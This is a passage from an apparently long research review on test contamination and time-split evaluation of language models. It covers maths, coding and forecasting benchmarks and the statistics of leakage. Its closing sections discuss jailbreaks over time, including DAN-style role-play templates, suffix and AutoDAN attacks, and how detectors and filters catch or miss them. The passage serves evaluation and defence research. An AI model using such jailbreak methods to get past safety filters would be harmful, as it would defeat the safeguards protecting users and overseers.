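A flat line might also come from how the questions are written, as the comparison in *Test of Time* suggested. Zhang and colleagues started with 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. A language model, o4-mini, turned theorems from these papers into single-answer questions that take more than five steps to solve. After automatic filtering, people checked the remaining 1,690 questions and removed 47, leaving 1,643 from 1,098 papers. Monthly quotas kept the numbers roughly even over the 26 months.

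The test covered eight models, two each from DeepSeek, OpenAI, Google and Meta, with training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. If training on the older papers had raised the models' scores, the scores should have fallen after the cutoffs. Instead, they rose by an average of 2.19 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.61 to 3.78). All eight models improved in physics, by 0.4 to 5.9 points. The average rise in physics was about 3.6 points, which implies an average rise of less than one point in mathematics.

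The confidence interval is probably too narrow because it treats the eight models' results in two subjects as 16 independent observations. The models answered the same questions, so a run of easy questions in 2025 would have raised most of their scores together. Zhang and colleagues call the rise a puzzle and suggest that recent papers may include more trivial results. Their argument requires only that the scores did not fall.

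They then made questions from the same pool without rewriting the text. They blanked out five meaningful terms in each paper's abstract and asked the models to fill them in. They did this for 400 papers and for those in an earlier collection, RealMath, with three models in each case. As a further check, they wrote multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's dated news summaries and had o4-mini reword them while keeping the answer options. The table gives the change in accuracy after each model's cutoff.

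| Questions | Models | Change after the cutoff, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model from theorems | 8 | +2.2 on average |
| Blanks in abstracts, same pool of papers | 3 | −0.7 to −2.3 |
| Blanks in abstracts, RealMath papers | 3 | −3.5 to −5.3 |
| Wikipedia events, original wording | 3 | −1.0 to −7.6 |
| Wikipedia events, reworded | 3 | −5.0 to +2.8 |

The drops in score on the first set of abstracts are small, and with about 2,000 blanks divided between the two periods, chance alone could move a model's score by about two points. However, two other scoring methods, based on overlapping words, mostly agreed on the direction, and the drops on RealMath are larger. Filling blanks and solving problems also take different skills. Remembering the wording helps a model fill blanks, almost by design, but a model that has read a theorem may still be unable to solve a problem about it. Comparing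 the two kinds of question therefore mixes the effect of wording with the effect of the task.

The experiment on LiveCodeBench avoids that problem because the task stays the same. Zhang and colleagues took its first release, 400 problems from May 2023 to March 2024, and had o4-mini rewrite each problem statement so that the same algorithm still solved it. GPT-4 and GPT-4o had both done worse on the newer problems in their original wording, but showed no clear decline on the rewritten versions. This is the expected result if the models remembered the text of the older problems, because rewriting removes that advantage. Only these two models were available. The DeepSeek model with the steepest decline had been withdrawn from service, so the experiment could not test whether rewriting would remove a drop that large.

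Rewording had less effect on the Wikipedia questions, where it reduced GPT-4o-mini's drop only from 7.6 points to 5.0. This makes sense because answering a question about an event requires knowing that the event happened, which rewording can't supply.

### Tracing answers back to training documents

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the mechanism inside a model. They used OLMo2-7B-Instruct, whose training data is public, and picked 40 papers that they knew were in it. For each paper they made one fill-in-the-blank question and one model-written question. They then used influence functions, a technique that estimates how much a model's prediction would change if one training document counted for slightly more. In its standard form the influence of a document z on a test answer is

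I(z) = −∇L(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

The loss L measures how badly the model predicts a piece of text. The gradient ∇L gives the direction of parameter change that changes the loss most, and H describes the loss's curvature. A document has a strong influence when learning from it moves the parameters in a direction that also affects the prediction of the test answer. H is far too large to compute for a language model, so researchers approximate it.

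For each question, the team ranked a sample of 10,000 training documents that included the 40 papers. The source paper ranked first for 77.5 percent of the fill-in-the-blank questions and in the top three for all of them. For the model-written questions, it ranked first for 17.5 percent and in the top three for 25 percent. All 40 papers were in the training data, so the difference comes from the questions.

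Zhang and colleagues admit that forty papers and one small model are thin evidence. Rewriting weakened the link between question and document, but the lower figure, 7 out of 40, means that some trace of the source often survived. A random ranking would put the right paper first only once in 10,000 tries.

### What a fall or a flat line can show

A drop in a model's score at its training cutoff, on items in their original published wording, suggests that the model was trained on the exact text of the older items. This evidence is strong when results from other models or other problem sources rule out a change in difficulty, as with DeepSeek and LeetCode, and weak otherwise. A steady score is much harder to interpret, because the model may not have been trained on the questions, or they may be worded too differently from the training text to trigger recall. Zhang and colleagues explicitly decline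 to infer from a steady score that a test is uncontaminated.

None of these studies tested refusals, but their results have a practical consequence for refusal tests. If an evaluator had a language model rewrite old and new attacks in a uniform style before comparing them, the rewriting would remove the signal that the time split is meant to detect. A model could have memorised every old attack string and still refuse the rewritten old and new attacks at the same rate.

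Contamination can also stay hidden until post-training. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) compared models trained on test items with clean versions of the same models. The contaminated models' scores jumped after training on the items, then fell back to the clean level as training on other text continued. After post-training, the gap reopened to more than two points in all but one case. A test of the base model would have missed the contamination, even though the model still retained information from the items.

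Memorisation of a test can sometimes be detected without a time split. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, let them continue writing after they had answered, and checked whether they produced other items from the same test. An item counted only if the question and its reference answer both appeared in full and neither was in the prompt. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96 percent of HumanEval, including a spelling mistake from the original, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9 percent. Marking every recited item wrong lowers ERNIE's HumanEval score from 100 to under 4. This correction is harsh, because the model could perhaps have solved many of those problems without having memorised them.

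A model's ability to recite a test problem is better evidence of exposure than a fall in its scores on newer problems, which may be harder. But recitation does not show how much the model's score depends on that exposure. A model that could recite a published jailbreak word for word would certainly have been trained on it, but might still refuse it because the request is harmful.

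## Forecasting tests and the limits of a before-and-after comparison

Forecasting researchers have done the most detailed work on how much exposure to a test raises a model's score, because exposure can ruin their tests completely. For example, a model that has read about an election result can "predict" it perfectly.

A forecasting question asks for the probability of an event, such as a rise in interest rates by June. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score,

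(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25 on every question.

The cleanest test is to ask a model about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take years. Researchers therefore often use a backtest, in which they ask the model to forecast events that have already happened as if from an earlier date. The common safeguard against leakage is the before-and-after comparison also used for programming problems, but Zhang and Stadie show in detail why this comparison cannot measure leakage.

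### ForecastBench and live questions

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) contains only questions that nobody can answer when forecasts are submitted, so the forecasts can be scored only once the answers are known. It releases 1,000 new questions every two weeks from nine sources. Four are prediction markets and forecasting sites, and five are regularly updated datasets on matters such as share prices and armed conflict. Developers receive the questions 24 hours before the deadline.

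Karger and colleagues avoid a fixed backtest partly because it would go out of date and rely on published training cutoffs, as time-split programming tests do. They add that developers have a financial interest in good scores and that outsiders may not notice subtle manipulation.

In 2024 expert forecasters clearly beat the best model. By July 2026 the gap had nearly closed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, people with consistently excellent records. The institute had last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it had to extrapolate the human score. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a similar result from a contest with a current human baseline. Ten professionals beat a team of the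 ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference well within chance (p = 0.935). These live results are stronger evidence than the earlier papers that claimed parity from backtests. *AI forecasting in 2026* treats those backtests as inconclusive because of information leaks.

A model cannot remember the outcome of a live question, but it may not have worked out its forecast for itself. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that many questions come from sites where people have already posted forecasts, so a model can match the crowd by copying it. They propose measuring how far a model improves on the crowd. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, made that comparison for ForecastBench's market questions in August 2026. Of the entrants with enough resolved questions, 442 had scored worse than the market price they were given.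 None had beaten it by a statistically significant margin after correction for the number of tests.

### Leaks that a cutoff date does not prevent

A backtest can leak the answer even if the model has never read about the event. Paleka and colleagues cite a 2021 question, "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100 years old?" If a model has information that the backtest is taking place in 2025, it can infer that the answer is no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could yet have marked the question "yes". At least 3.8 percent of the questions in one published dataset, and at least 10 percent in another, had this kind of flaw. Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different flaw, because news reports mostly cover things that happened. On one such dataset, even weak classifiers got more than 80 percent of the yes-or-no questions right.

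Search tools can also reveal later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and restricted the results to dates before 2020, they got pages about American electoral procedure. Few people would have connected the search term with that subject before the Capitol riot of January 6, 2021. One page had the wrong date. Another was probably old, but later events had led the search engine to rank it highly.

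Published cutoffs are unreliable too. A version of GPT-4o gave its cutoff as October 2023 and returned no information about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When the researchers put a November 2023 cutoff in the prompt, it gave the correct date of the meeting, which the two governments had announced on November 8. The answer may have been a guess, since newspapers were discussing a November visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a firm limit unless someone later updates the model or its instructions.

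Paleka and colleagues also warn that the Brier score, where lower is better, depends heavily on the mix of questions. A forecaster who knows only an event's base rate, b, and always predicts it has an expected score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin-flip questions and 0.0475 for events with a 5 percent chance. If a test has a larger share of questions about rare events after the cutoff than before it, the average score will fall at the cutoff even though the model's skill has not changed. Outcomes can also be correlated. One presidential election can decide dozens of questions about the following year, so a thousand questions may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent ones would. Paleka and colleagues argue that these flaws make published results hard to trust, but do not claim to have shown that the flaws inflated any of them.

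Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not solve the problem. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 477 questions and told them to use only knowledge from before 2023. The models still did much better on questions that resolved before their cutoffs than on those that resolved afterwards. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap overall, 91 percent in business and 33 percent in politics. The models' written reasoning rarely mentioned later events, so an evaluator reading it would have seen little sign of a leak.

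The 52 percent that remained is also a before-and-after difference, so it may be due to the later questions being harder. Li and colleagues tested this with questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before DeepSeek-V3.2's cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, where lower is better. On questions that were new to both, DeepSeek-V3.2 was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. Difficulty alone can't explain that reversal, because both models answered the same questions. But DeepSeek-V3.2 had also been trained on several more months of news, which would have helped it even if none of that news had reported the outcomes.

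### Observed loss, honest loss and leakage

Zhang and Stadie put this ambiguity into a formula. Let P be the model's forecast and Y the outcome. Let x describe how difficult a question is, for example by the forecast of a human crowd. Let g be the time from the training cutoff to the day the question resolves, so that g is negative for events the model may have read about. The observed loss m(x, g) is the average of (P − Y)² over questions with that difficulty and timing. It has two parts:

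m(x, g) = m₀(x, g) − L(x, g).

The honest loss m₀ is the loss the same model would have if it used only legitimate knowledge. Leakage, L, is the amount by which memorised outcomes reduce the loss. Zhang and Stadie assume that L is never negative and is zero after the cutoff, since a model cannot have read about something that had not yet happened. The evaluator wants to know the inflation B, the average of L over questions from before the cutoff.

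The evaluator can observe the honest loss, m₀, directly after the cutoff, but can observe only the difference between m₀ and L before it. If m₀ stayed constant over time, the evaluator could infer its earlier value from the later scores, but it varies with how recent the model's information is. A model with a cutoff in June has been trained on a lot of text about the economy in May, which is a fair basis for a forecast about July but a poor one for the following March.

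Scores cannot separate honest loss from leakage. Let m be the loss the evaluator observed before the cutoff, and choose any number t between 0 and 1. If the honest loss was m + t(1 − m) and leakage lowered it by t(1 − m), the evaluator would observe m whatever the value of t. Inflation is t times the average of 1 − m, so it can be anything from zero up to that average. More questions would make the estimate of m more precise but would not help determine t.

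Suppose a model's average loss is 0.10 before the cutoff and 0.20 after it. Inflation could be zero, if the model had more background information about the earlier period, or 0.10, if its honest loss was the same in both periods. It could even be 0.90, but only if the model would otherwise have given the wrong answer a probability of 100 percent every time. An evaluator might reasonably assume that the model would have done at least as well as someone who always answers 50 percent. Under that assumption, its honest loss before the cutoff is at most 0.25, and inflation could still be anywhere from zero to 0.15.

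Zhang and Stadie then ran the usual check on five leading models, using questions whose outcomes the models should not have been able to memorise. They took 1,646 resolved market questions from the ForecastBench archive and scored each forecast by its improvement on the crowd's forecast c₀:

s = (c₀ − Y)² − (P − Y)².

For each model, they kept only questions that resolved at least 30 days after its documented cutoff, and split them at the median date. Four of the five models (GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5) did significantly better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061. Under the usual check, this would have counted as leakage in all four. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of 0.017.

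MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff and therefore the shortest test period. When the researchers restricted all five models to that period, March to July 2026, none of the gaps differed significantly from zero. GPT-5.5's gap fell from 0.061 to 0.008. The researchers conclude that the gap grows with the length of the test period. Changes in the questions or in the crowd's accuracy may also have contributed, but that would be just as much of a problem for the check.

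They also take the result as support for the documented cutoffs. That support is weak, because a model whose training data ended a few months later than stated would still not have been trained on outcomes from March 2026 onwards. Some of the gaps over the longer periods could therefore be due to real leakage past an inaccurate cutoff. The proof does not depend on these dates.

### How partial recall affects a score

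A model need not remember an outcome clearly to benefit from it. Zhang and Stadie assume that leaked information moves the honest forecast P_hon some fraction w of the way towards the truth:

P = (1 − w) × P_hon + w × Y.

Subtracting Y from both sides gives P − Y = (1 − w)(P_hon − Y), so the error shrinks by the factor 1 − w. The loss is the square of the error. If the honest loss on the question is b₀ = (P_hon − Y)², the new loss is (1 − w)²b₀, and the saving is

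b₀ − (1 − w)²b₀ = b₀ × w(2 − w).

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would have given a 40 percent chance to something that then happened, so that b₀ = 0.36. Partial recall with w = 0.5 moves the forecast to 70 percent and cuts the loss to 0.09. That reduction of 0.27 is 75 percent of the reduction from complete recall. With w = 0.3, the forecast rises only to 58 percent, but the reduction in loss is still 51 percent of the maximum.

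How much leakage improves the score also depends on b₀, so leakage matters most for questions the model would otherwise have got badly wrong. If the forecast without leakage was 90 percent and the event happened, even complete recall improves the score by only 0.01. An average contamination rate is therefore a poor guide to inflation, because the same number of memorised outcomes can improve the score a lot or hardly at all.

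Partial recall gives a large benefit because the error is squared. In a pass-or-fail test, such as a programming problem, recall inflates the success rate by w(1 − p₀), where p₀ is the chance of success without recall, so halving the recall halves the inflation. Refusal rates follow the same linear rule if a remembered prompt always leads to a refusal.

The formula combines a model's memorisation of outcomes with the effect of that memory on its forecasts. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) tests for each with a separate regression.

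### Three sources of outside information

A known cutoff and a control model both pin down the honest loss before the cutoff, in different ways. Paraphrases do not.

**A known cutoff.** A model's honest ability should change gradually over time, while memorised outcomes stop abruptly at the cutoff. The evaluator estimates the loss just before and just after that date and takes the difference:

J = m(x, 0⁺) − m(x, 0⁻) = L(x, 0⁻).

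The honest loss is the same just before and just after the cutoff, so subtracting one side from the other cancels it and leaves the leakage just before the cutoff. Statisticians call this method regression discontinuity. It needs an accurate cutoff date, plenty of questions close to that date and no sudden change in the questions there. It measures leakage only near the cutoff, and extending the estimate to older questions requires an assumption about how the honest loss changes over time.

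A real jump at the cutoff may also be smaller than the leakage for earlier events. Reports of the last events before the cutoff may not have reached the training data, and some events just after it are practically settled beforehand, such as an election in which one candidate has a decisive lead in the polls.

**A control model.** The evaluator can compare the target's change in loss with that of a model that has not seen any of the outcomes. If Δ is the loss after the cutoff minus the loss before it, then

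B = Δ(target) − Δ(control).

A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the control's change in loss from the target's. If the target's loss rises from 0.12 to 0.20 and the control's from 0.18 to 0.23, the estimated inflation is 0.08 − 0.05 = 0.03. The control can be better or worse than the target overall, because a constant difference cancels out. But the estimate assumes that, without leakage, both losses would change by the same amount over time. A weak control may gain little from recent news, so its loss hardly changes, and the benefit the target gets from fresher knowledge is then mistaken for leakage.

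The ideal control would be the same model, retrained without the later text. *DatedGPT* (2026) comes close with a family of models that have yearly cutoffs. It used them to judge the sentiment of news headlines and predict share returns. It compared a version that predated each headline with the latest version, and concluded that hindsight inflates predictive performance. Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model this way. If a test covers several years, a version trained only on text from before that period would also be too old to represent the model under test.

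**Paraphrases.** The evaluator asks each question in several wordings, averages the forecasts and checks whether the errors follow a pattern. A model that half-remembers outcomes leans the right way but not far enough, so its high forecasts tend to be too low and its low forecasts too high. If the honest forecasts match those of a well-calibrated crowd, the covariance between forecast and error is

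Cov(P, Y − P) = w(1 − w) × average of c₀(1 − c₀).

The covariance is zero at w = 0 and largest at w = 0.5. It is zero again at w = 1, because a model that remembers every outcome makes no errors, so the test cannot detect complete memorisation. It also cannot measure inflation, since w = 0.2 and w = 0.8 give the same covariance but reduce the honest loss by 36 and 96 percent respectively.

Language models are often overconfident, which pushes the covariance below zero, so the evaluator must first correct their forecasts using questions free of leakage. When Zhang and Stadie tried this on Qwen3.5 with real questions, one correction method gave a significant result and another did not. They had decided beforehand to require the methods to agree, so they did not count the result as a detection.

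### Leakage planted on purpose

The estimators are easier to trust if they give the right answer when the amount of leakage is known. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) makes this check possible for ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. The researchers trained pairs of models from scratch on the same English web text, but gave one model in each pair extra passages, including test questions with answers. They randomly chose whether to insert each item 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so the frequently repeated questions should be no easier than the others. They also removed 7,540 matching documents from the original text to keep the counts accurate.

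Zhang and Stadie reanalysed the published results for the largest pair of models, each with 8 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They averaged the results of four tests and subtracted the small difference between the two models on items that neither had seen.

| Copies in the training data | Gain in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
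| 4 | 7.5 |
| 16 | 20.7 |
| 64 | 38.0 |
| 256 | 40.3 |

The clean model's accuracy varied by up to about five points between these groups of questions, so the gain from four copies is uncertain, but the larger gains are not. Wei, Godbole and colleagues found that models memorised the same material less well when the training corpus was larger, and could forget it if it appeared only early in training. Llama 3 trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble models, so these gains do not transfer directly to commercial models.

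Hubble's questions have no dates, so Zhang and Stadie built a second experiment to include recency. They continued training two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, on 95 million tokens of text mixed with invented news articles about real forecasting questions. The first copy's articles stated the outcomes. The second copy's articles were the same but with the outcomes removed, so it gained the same background knowledge without the answers. As a check, another model had to be able to answer the questions from the first version of the articles but not from the second.

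The experiment covered 988 questions, each randomly assigned 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of its articles. Questions with no articles showed no inflation (−0.003, confidence interval −0.025 to +0.017). One copy reduced the loss by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04 and 64 copies by 0.063.

Leakage also helped more on hard questions, as the formula predicts. At 64 copies, the gain was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted an even larger gain on the hardest fifth because it used a single value of w for every question. The model moved less towards the truth on those questions, with w at about 0.16 compared with about 0.5 on the easier ones.

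The researchers then measured the jump at the experiment's artificial cutoff, as an outside auditor would. The contaminated copy showed a jump of 0.052, while the clean copy's jump of 0.012 was not significant. A false cutoff 120 days earlier gave no significant jump. The method detected the leakage at the right date, but its estimate of 0.052 was about twice the true average inflation of 0.024.

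Part of the excess came from a side effect of the training. The outcome was "no" in 83 percent of the questions with planted articles, and the contaminated copy became about nine percentage points less likely to predict "yes" on every question, including those without planted articles. This shift did little harm before the cutoff, where fewer than a fifth of the outcomes were "yes". After the cutoff, more than a third were "yes", and the shift raised the copy's loss by 0.028. A jump can therefore include a general change in the model's answers as well as recall of particular ones. Safety training could produce a similar effect if many examples of refusal made a model more likely to refuse any request.

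### Results on released models

Zhang and Stadie found excess drops in pass@1 on LiveCodeBench for two models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They measured each model's drop between problems from before and after its cutoff, within 160 days of that date, and subtracted the drop for models with cutoffs in 2025, which could have seen problems from both periods. The excess drop was 0.090 for GPT-4o (October 2023 cutoff) and 0.095 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (April 2024 cutoff).

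The GPT-4o result held up when the researchers adjusted for difficulty. Claude's fell to 0.079, with a confidence interval that just included zero, so it is weaker evidence. Four models with cutoffs later in 2024 showed no clear sign of leakage. GPT-5's estimate was −0.119, significantly below zero, because the control models improved more than it did on the newer problems. The method depends on the controls changing over time in the same way as the tested model, and this result shows that they did not for GPT-5, since negative leakage is not a plausible explanation.

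For forecasting, Zhang and Stadie compared five models with GPT-5, which they had chosen as the control before looking at the results. They set the dividing date at July 2025. The detection limit in the table is 2.8 times the standard error. A test at the 5 percent level would detect an effect of that size 80 percent of the time.

| Model | Simple before-and-after gap | Gap after subtracting GPT-5's | Detection limit |
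|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | +0.060 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.024 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +0.006 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| GLM-4.7 | +0.009 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +0.039 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

None of the adjusted gaps is significantly above zero, although all five simple gaps are positive and an auditor might read them as leakage. When the researchers replaced GPT-5 as the control with the much weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, Qwen3.5's adjusted gap rose from 0.020 to 0.055. They expect this kind of error when the control is poorly matched.

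These results do not rule out leakage. In the planted experiment, 64 copies of the articles produced an effect of 0.063, and the test of Qwen3.5 would probably have missed an effect that size. Qwen3.5's makers give its cutoff only as 2026, so it could have seen outcomes from both before and after the dividing date, and equal leakage on both sides would cancel out in the comparison. A separate test of four models at their own cutoffs also found no significant jumps, with detection limits between 0.053 and 0.111.

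GPT-5.5 was the exception in a third design. ForecastBench keeps forecasts that models submitted before the outcomes were known, so they cannot contain leakage. Zhang and Stadie compared GPT-5.5's backtest with archived forecasts from two older OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5's advantage fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff (confidence interval 0.057 to 0.124).

Only 60 questions came from before the cutoff, while 339 came from after it. The method also gave some significant jumps at dates where no model had a cutoff, so its confidence intervals are probably too narrow. But the largest of those false jumps was 0.048, which is below the lower end of GPT-5.5's interval. Zhang and Stadie describe the result as a sign of contamination at the cutoff and do not use it to correct GPT-5.5's overall score.

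GPT-5.5 was also one of the four models in the test that found no significant jumps, where its estimate was 0.034. The controls in that test were MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both have January 2026 cutoffs. They could have memorised many of the same outcomes as GPT-5.5, in which case subtracting their scores would have hidden part of a real effect.

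## Testing defences on attacks that appeared later

Two problems complicate a temporal holdout for refusals. First, an attack can have several dates that matter for leakage, because people reuse and rewrite it and a developer may learn of it before the public does, whereas a forecasting question has only the day it resolves. Second, attackers tend to publish whatever works on the models available at the time. The most detailed study of dated attacks partly avoids these problems by testing a separate detector instead of a chat model.

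### Ten months of attacks on one detector

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 dated attacks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. Each attack is a single message made up of a human-written template and a payload. The benign prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

The researchers fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the first month of data to flag attacks before they reached a chatbot. They did not update it after that, and the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2 percent to 5.5 percent over the next nine months.

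They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. The current version labelled the week's prompts, and the next version trained on those labels as if they were correct. With the threshold set so that 0.1 percent of benign prompts raised a false alarm, the miss rate over the whole period was 0.3 percent, compared with about 4 percent for the detector that was never retrained. Training on human labels gave the same result. The 4 percent figure has a margin of error of two percentage points, which is smaller than the improvement.

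Self-labelling worked because the attacks changed slowly and the detector was accurate from the start. When the researchers began with one week of labelled data and retrained every two months, the detector caught 95.5 percent of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3 percent, but it would have caught just as many without retraining.

Piet and colleagues tested a filter and treated the chatbot behind it as fixed, so the rise from 0.2 to 5.5 percent doesn't directly measure how well a chat model's own refusals work against later attacks. The attackers were trying to get past chatbots and had never encountered this filter, so the result is easier to interpret in one respect, because nobody had selected the later attacks for their ability to fool it.

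### How votes stood in for attackers

About 3,000 of the 3,900 attacks come from a simulation based on JailbreakChat, a website where people uploaded templates and voted on whether they worked. Piet and colleagues recovered 76 usable templates from 188 archived copies of the site and estimated how many votes each template had on each day. They drew ten attacks for every day of the period.

Each draw imitated one of two kinds of user, with equal probability. A novice picks popular templates, so the probability of choosing template i is proportional to its net votes vᵢ (upvotes minus downvotes). An experienced user follows trends, so the probability is proportional to dvᵢ/dt, the rate at which the template is gaining votes. Negative values count as zero in both cases. The model is plausible, but votes are only a rough guide to what people sent to chatbots.

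The other 900 or so attacks have real posting dates and come from JailbreakHub, a collection of prompts from online forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers relabelled it because many of its "jailbreaks" were role-play stories that could not be used with an arbitrary harmful request.

The 3,000 attacks come from 76 templates, so each template appears about 40 times on average. The researchers gave every attack a different payload so that the detector could not memorise common phrases, but the same templates recur for months. When a template recurs, a detector retrained weekly has usually already trained on it. The detector's 0.3 percent miss rate therefore mostly shows how well it catches new payloads in known templates, which are the easiest kind of new attack to detect.

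Repeated templates also lower the miss rate of the detector that never retrained. Suppose half of the last month's attacks used templates from the first month, and the detector caught all of those. An overall miss rate of 5.5 percent would then mean a miss rate of 11 percent on the newer templates.

In a separate test, Piet and colleagues used attack families that the data did not contain. They generated 1,200 prompts with the suffix attack from 2023 and 1,600 with AutoDAN, another automated method. Among the prompts that drew harmful replies, the continuously retrained detector caught only 14 percent of the suffix attacks and 10 percent of the AutoDAN attacks. The suffix method became public in July 2023, in the middle of the ten months, so it was not new by date. The detector lost about five points over nine months of drift, compared with more than eighty on an unfamiliar family.

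The researchers also built a monitor that detects attacks by their effect on a small chatbot rather than by their appearance. It separates the template from the payload, combines the template with ten other harmful requests, and checks whether the chatbot answers them. This monitor caught 79 percent of the same suffix attacks and 51 percent of the AutoDAN attacks. It raised false alarms on 1 percent of benign prompts, and its accuracy stayed steady over the ten months.

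### Which date belongs to an attack

*JailbreaksOverTime* dates each JailbreakChat template to the day it received the most net votes and ignores any earlier votes. That day is a reasonable estimate of when a template became widely known, but it is too late for a test of memorisation because a developer could have collected the template well before then.

The date an attack first appeared is hard to establish. *Do Anything Now* (2023), the study behind JailbreakHub, gathered 1,405 jailbreak prompts from 14 sources and grouped them by similarity of wording. The researchers first saw the best-known template, which tells the model to play a character called DAN who has no rules, on a Reddit forum on January 8, 2023. Variants reached other forums about a month later. Prompts appeared on prompt-sharing websites an average of 23 days later than on Reddit and the chat platform Discord. One group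 of prompts took 142 days to spread from Discord to Reddit, apparently because users had asked one another to keep it off public platforms to avoid detection.

A developer may also know about an attack that the public has never seen. The 28 jailbreaks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) include submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses, and attacks by testers at the British and American AI safety institutes. Such an attack could be published long after the developer had trained against it.

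A benchmark released in 2026 may consist of templates from 2023, so its release date is weak evidence of whether a model has trained on them. An evaluator has to trace each item back to the earliest known appearance of its text and, for a claim about new ideas, to the earliest member of its attack family.

An attack family that looks new may still resemble earlier ones in the model's internal activity. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* recorded the internal activity of a Mistral model as it processed 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers published over two years. Prompts from different families often produced similar activity despite very different wording. The overlap appeared in a two-dimensional plot, which may hide differences in other dimensions.

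Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, define an attack as unseen if it comes from a method outside a known set, regardless of its date. They look for a run of prompts that produce internal activity in the model matching none of the known methods. Their two detectors found 46 and 65 percent of the unseen sources. This definition is closer than a date cutoff to what a family holdout needs, but identifying new methods from a model's internal activity is still unreliable.

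The model also has several dates, because its pretraining, safety training and filters can have different cutoffs. An attack that appeared after both pretraining and safety training ended may still encounter a filter that someone updated last week. Piet and colleagues note that retraining a large model is slow and expensive, so its safety training often lags months behind the latest attacks, whereas a separate classifier can be updated much faster. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a small guardrail model that went through six rounds of updates as new jailbreaks and kinds of harmful content appeared in live traffic.

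For a commercial chatbot, the relevant cutoff is the latest date on which information about the attack could have reached any part of the system. Zhang and Stadie's work on forecasting assumes a frozen model with no search tools and no fine-tuning after the cutoff. An evaluator can meet that condition by downloading an open model and running it without a filter. With a commercial service, usually only the developer knows whether it is met.

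### Why later attacks can succeed without any memorisation

Suppose an evaluator gets all these dates right and finds that a model refuses most attacks from before its cutoff but few from after it. Memorisation is one explanation. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives several reasons why fixed tests go out of date: developers fix the weaknesses that known attacks expose, test prompts leak into safety training, and attackers invent new methods. Each of these can also produce this drop in refusals.

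Public attacks are also a selected sample, because people share attacks that work on models they can use. In the forum data for *Do Anything Now*, templates that didn't spread usually disappeared soon after being posted, and the researchers suspect this was because they were less effective. Papers about failed attacks are also hard to publish. Some benchmark builders openly select for effectiveness. For example, *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) generates a large pool of candidate attacks and keeps an effective subset as the test.

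The effect could be large. Suppose an old and a new version of a model each resist 80 percent of the ideas that attackers try, and attackers publish only the ideas that beat the current version. If success against one version is unrelated to success against the other, the new version would resist 80 percent of the attacks published against the old version and none of those published against itself, even though neither version has trained on any attack.

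Real attacks transfer between models, so the true effect must be smaller. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) rebuilt 30 published attacks and ran them on ten models. Twenty succeeded at least half the time on six or more models. If half of the attacks that beat the old version in the imaginary case also beat the new one, the new version would resist 50 percent of the old attacks and still none of the attacks found against it.

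Later attacks are not always stronger. In *Do Anything Now*, the group of templates that appeared last was not necessarily the most effective, so an evaluator can't correct for selection by assuming that attacks improve at a steady rate.

As with recency in forecasting, something other than memorisation changes at the same date. A model could therefore fail a before-and-after check on attacks solely because of how the attacks were selected.

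A forecaster's knowledge becomes outdated gradually, but selection against a particular model can begin abruptly, on the day the public gets access to it. A model's release date is a safe cutoff for forecasting questions. With attacks, however, outsiders can start tuning their prompts to the model on that date, so a jump at the cutoff could come entirely from selection.

Attacks that appear after a model's safety training ends but before its release avoid both problems, at least in principle, because the developer could not have trained the model on them and outsiders could not have tuned them against it. But this period may last only a few weeks, and outsiders seldom know when safety training ended.

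### The same attacks on successive versions

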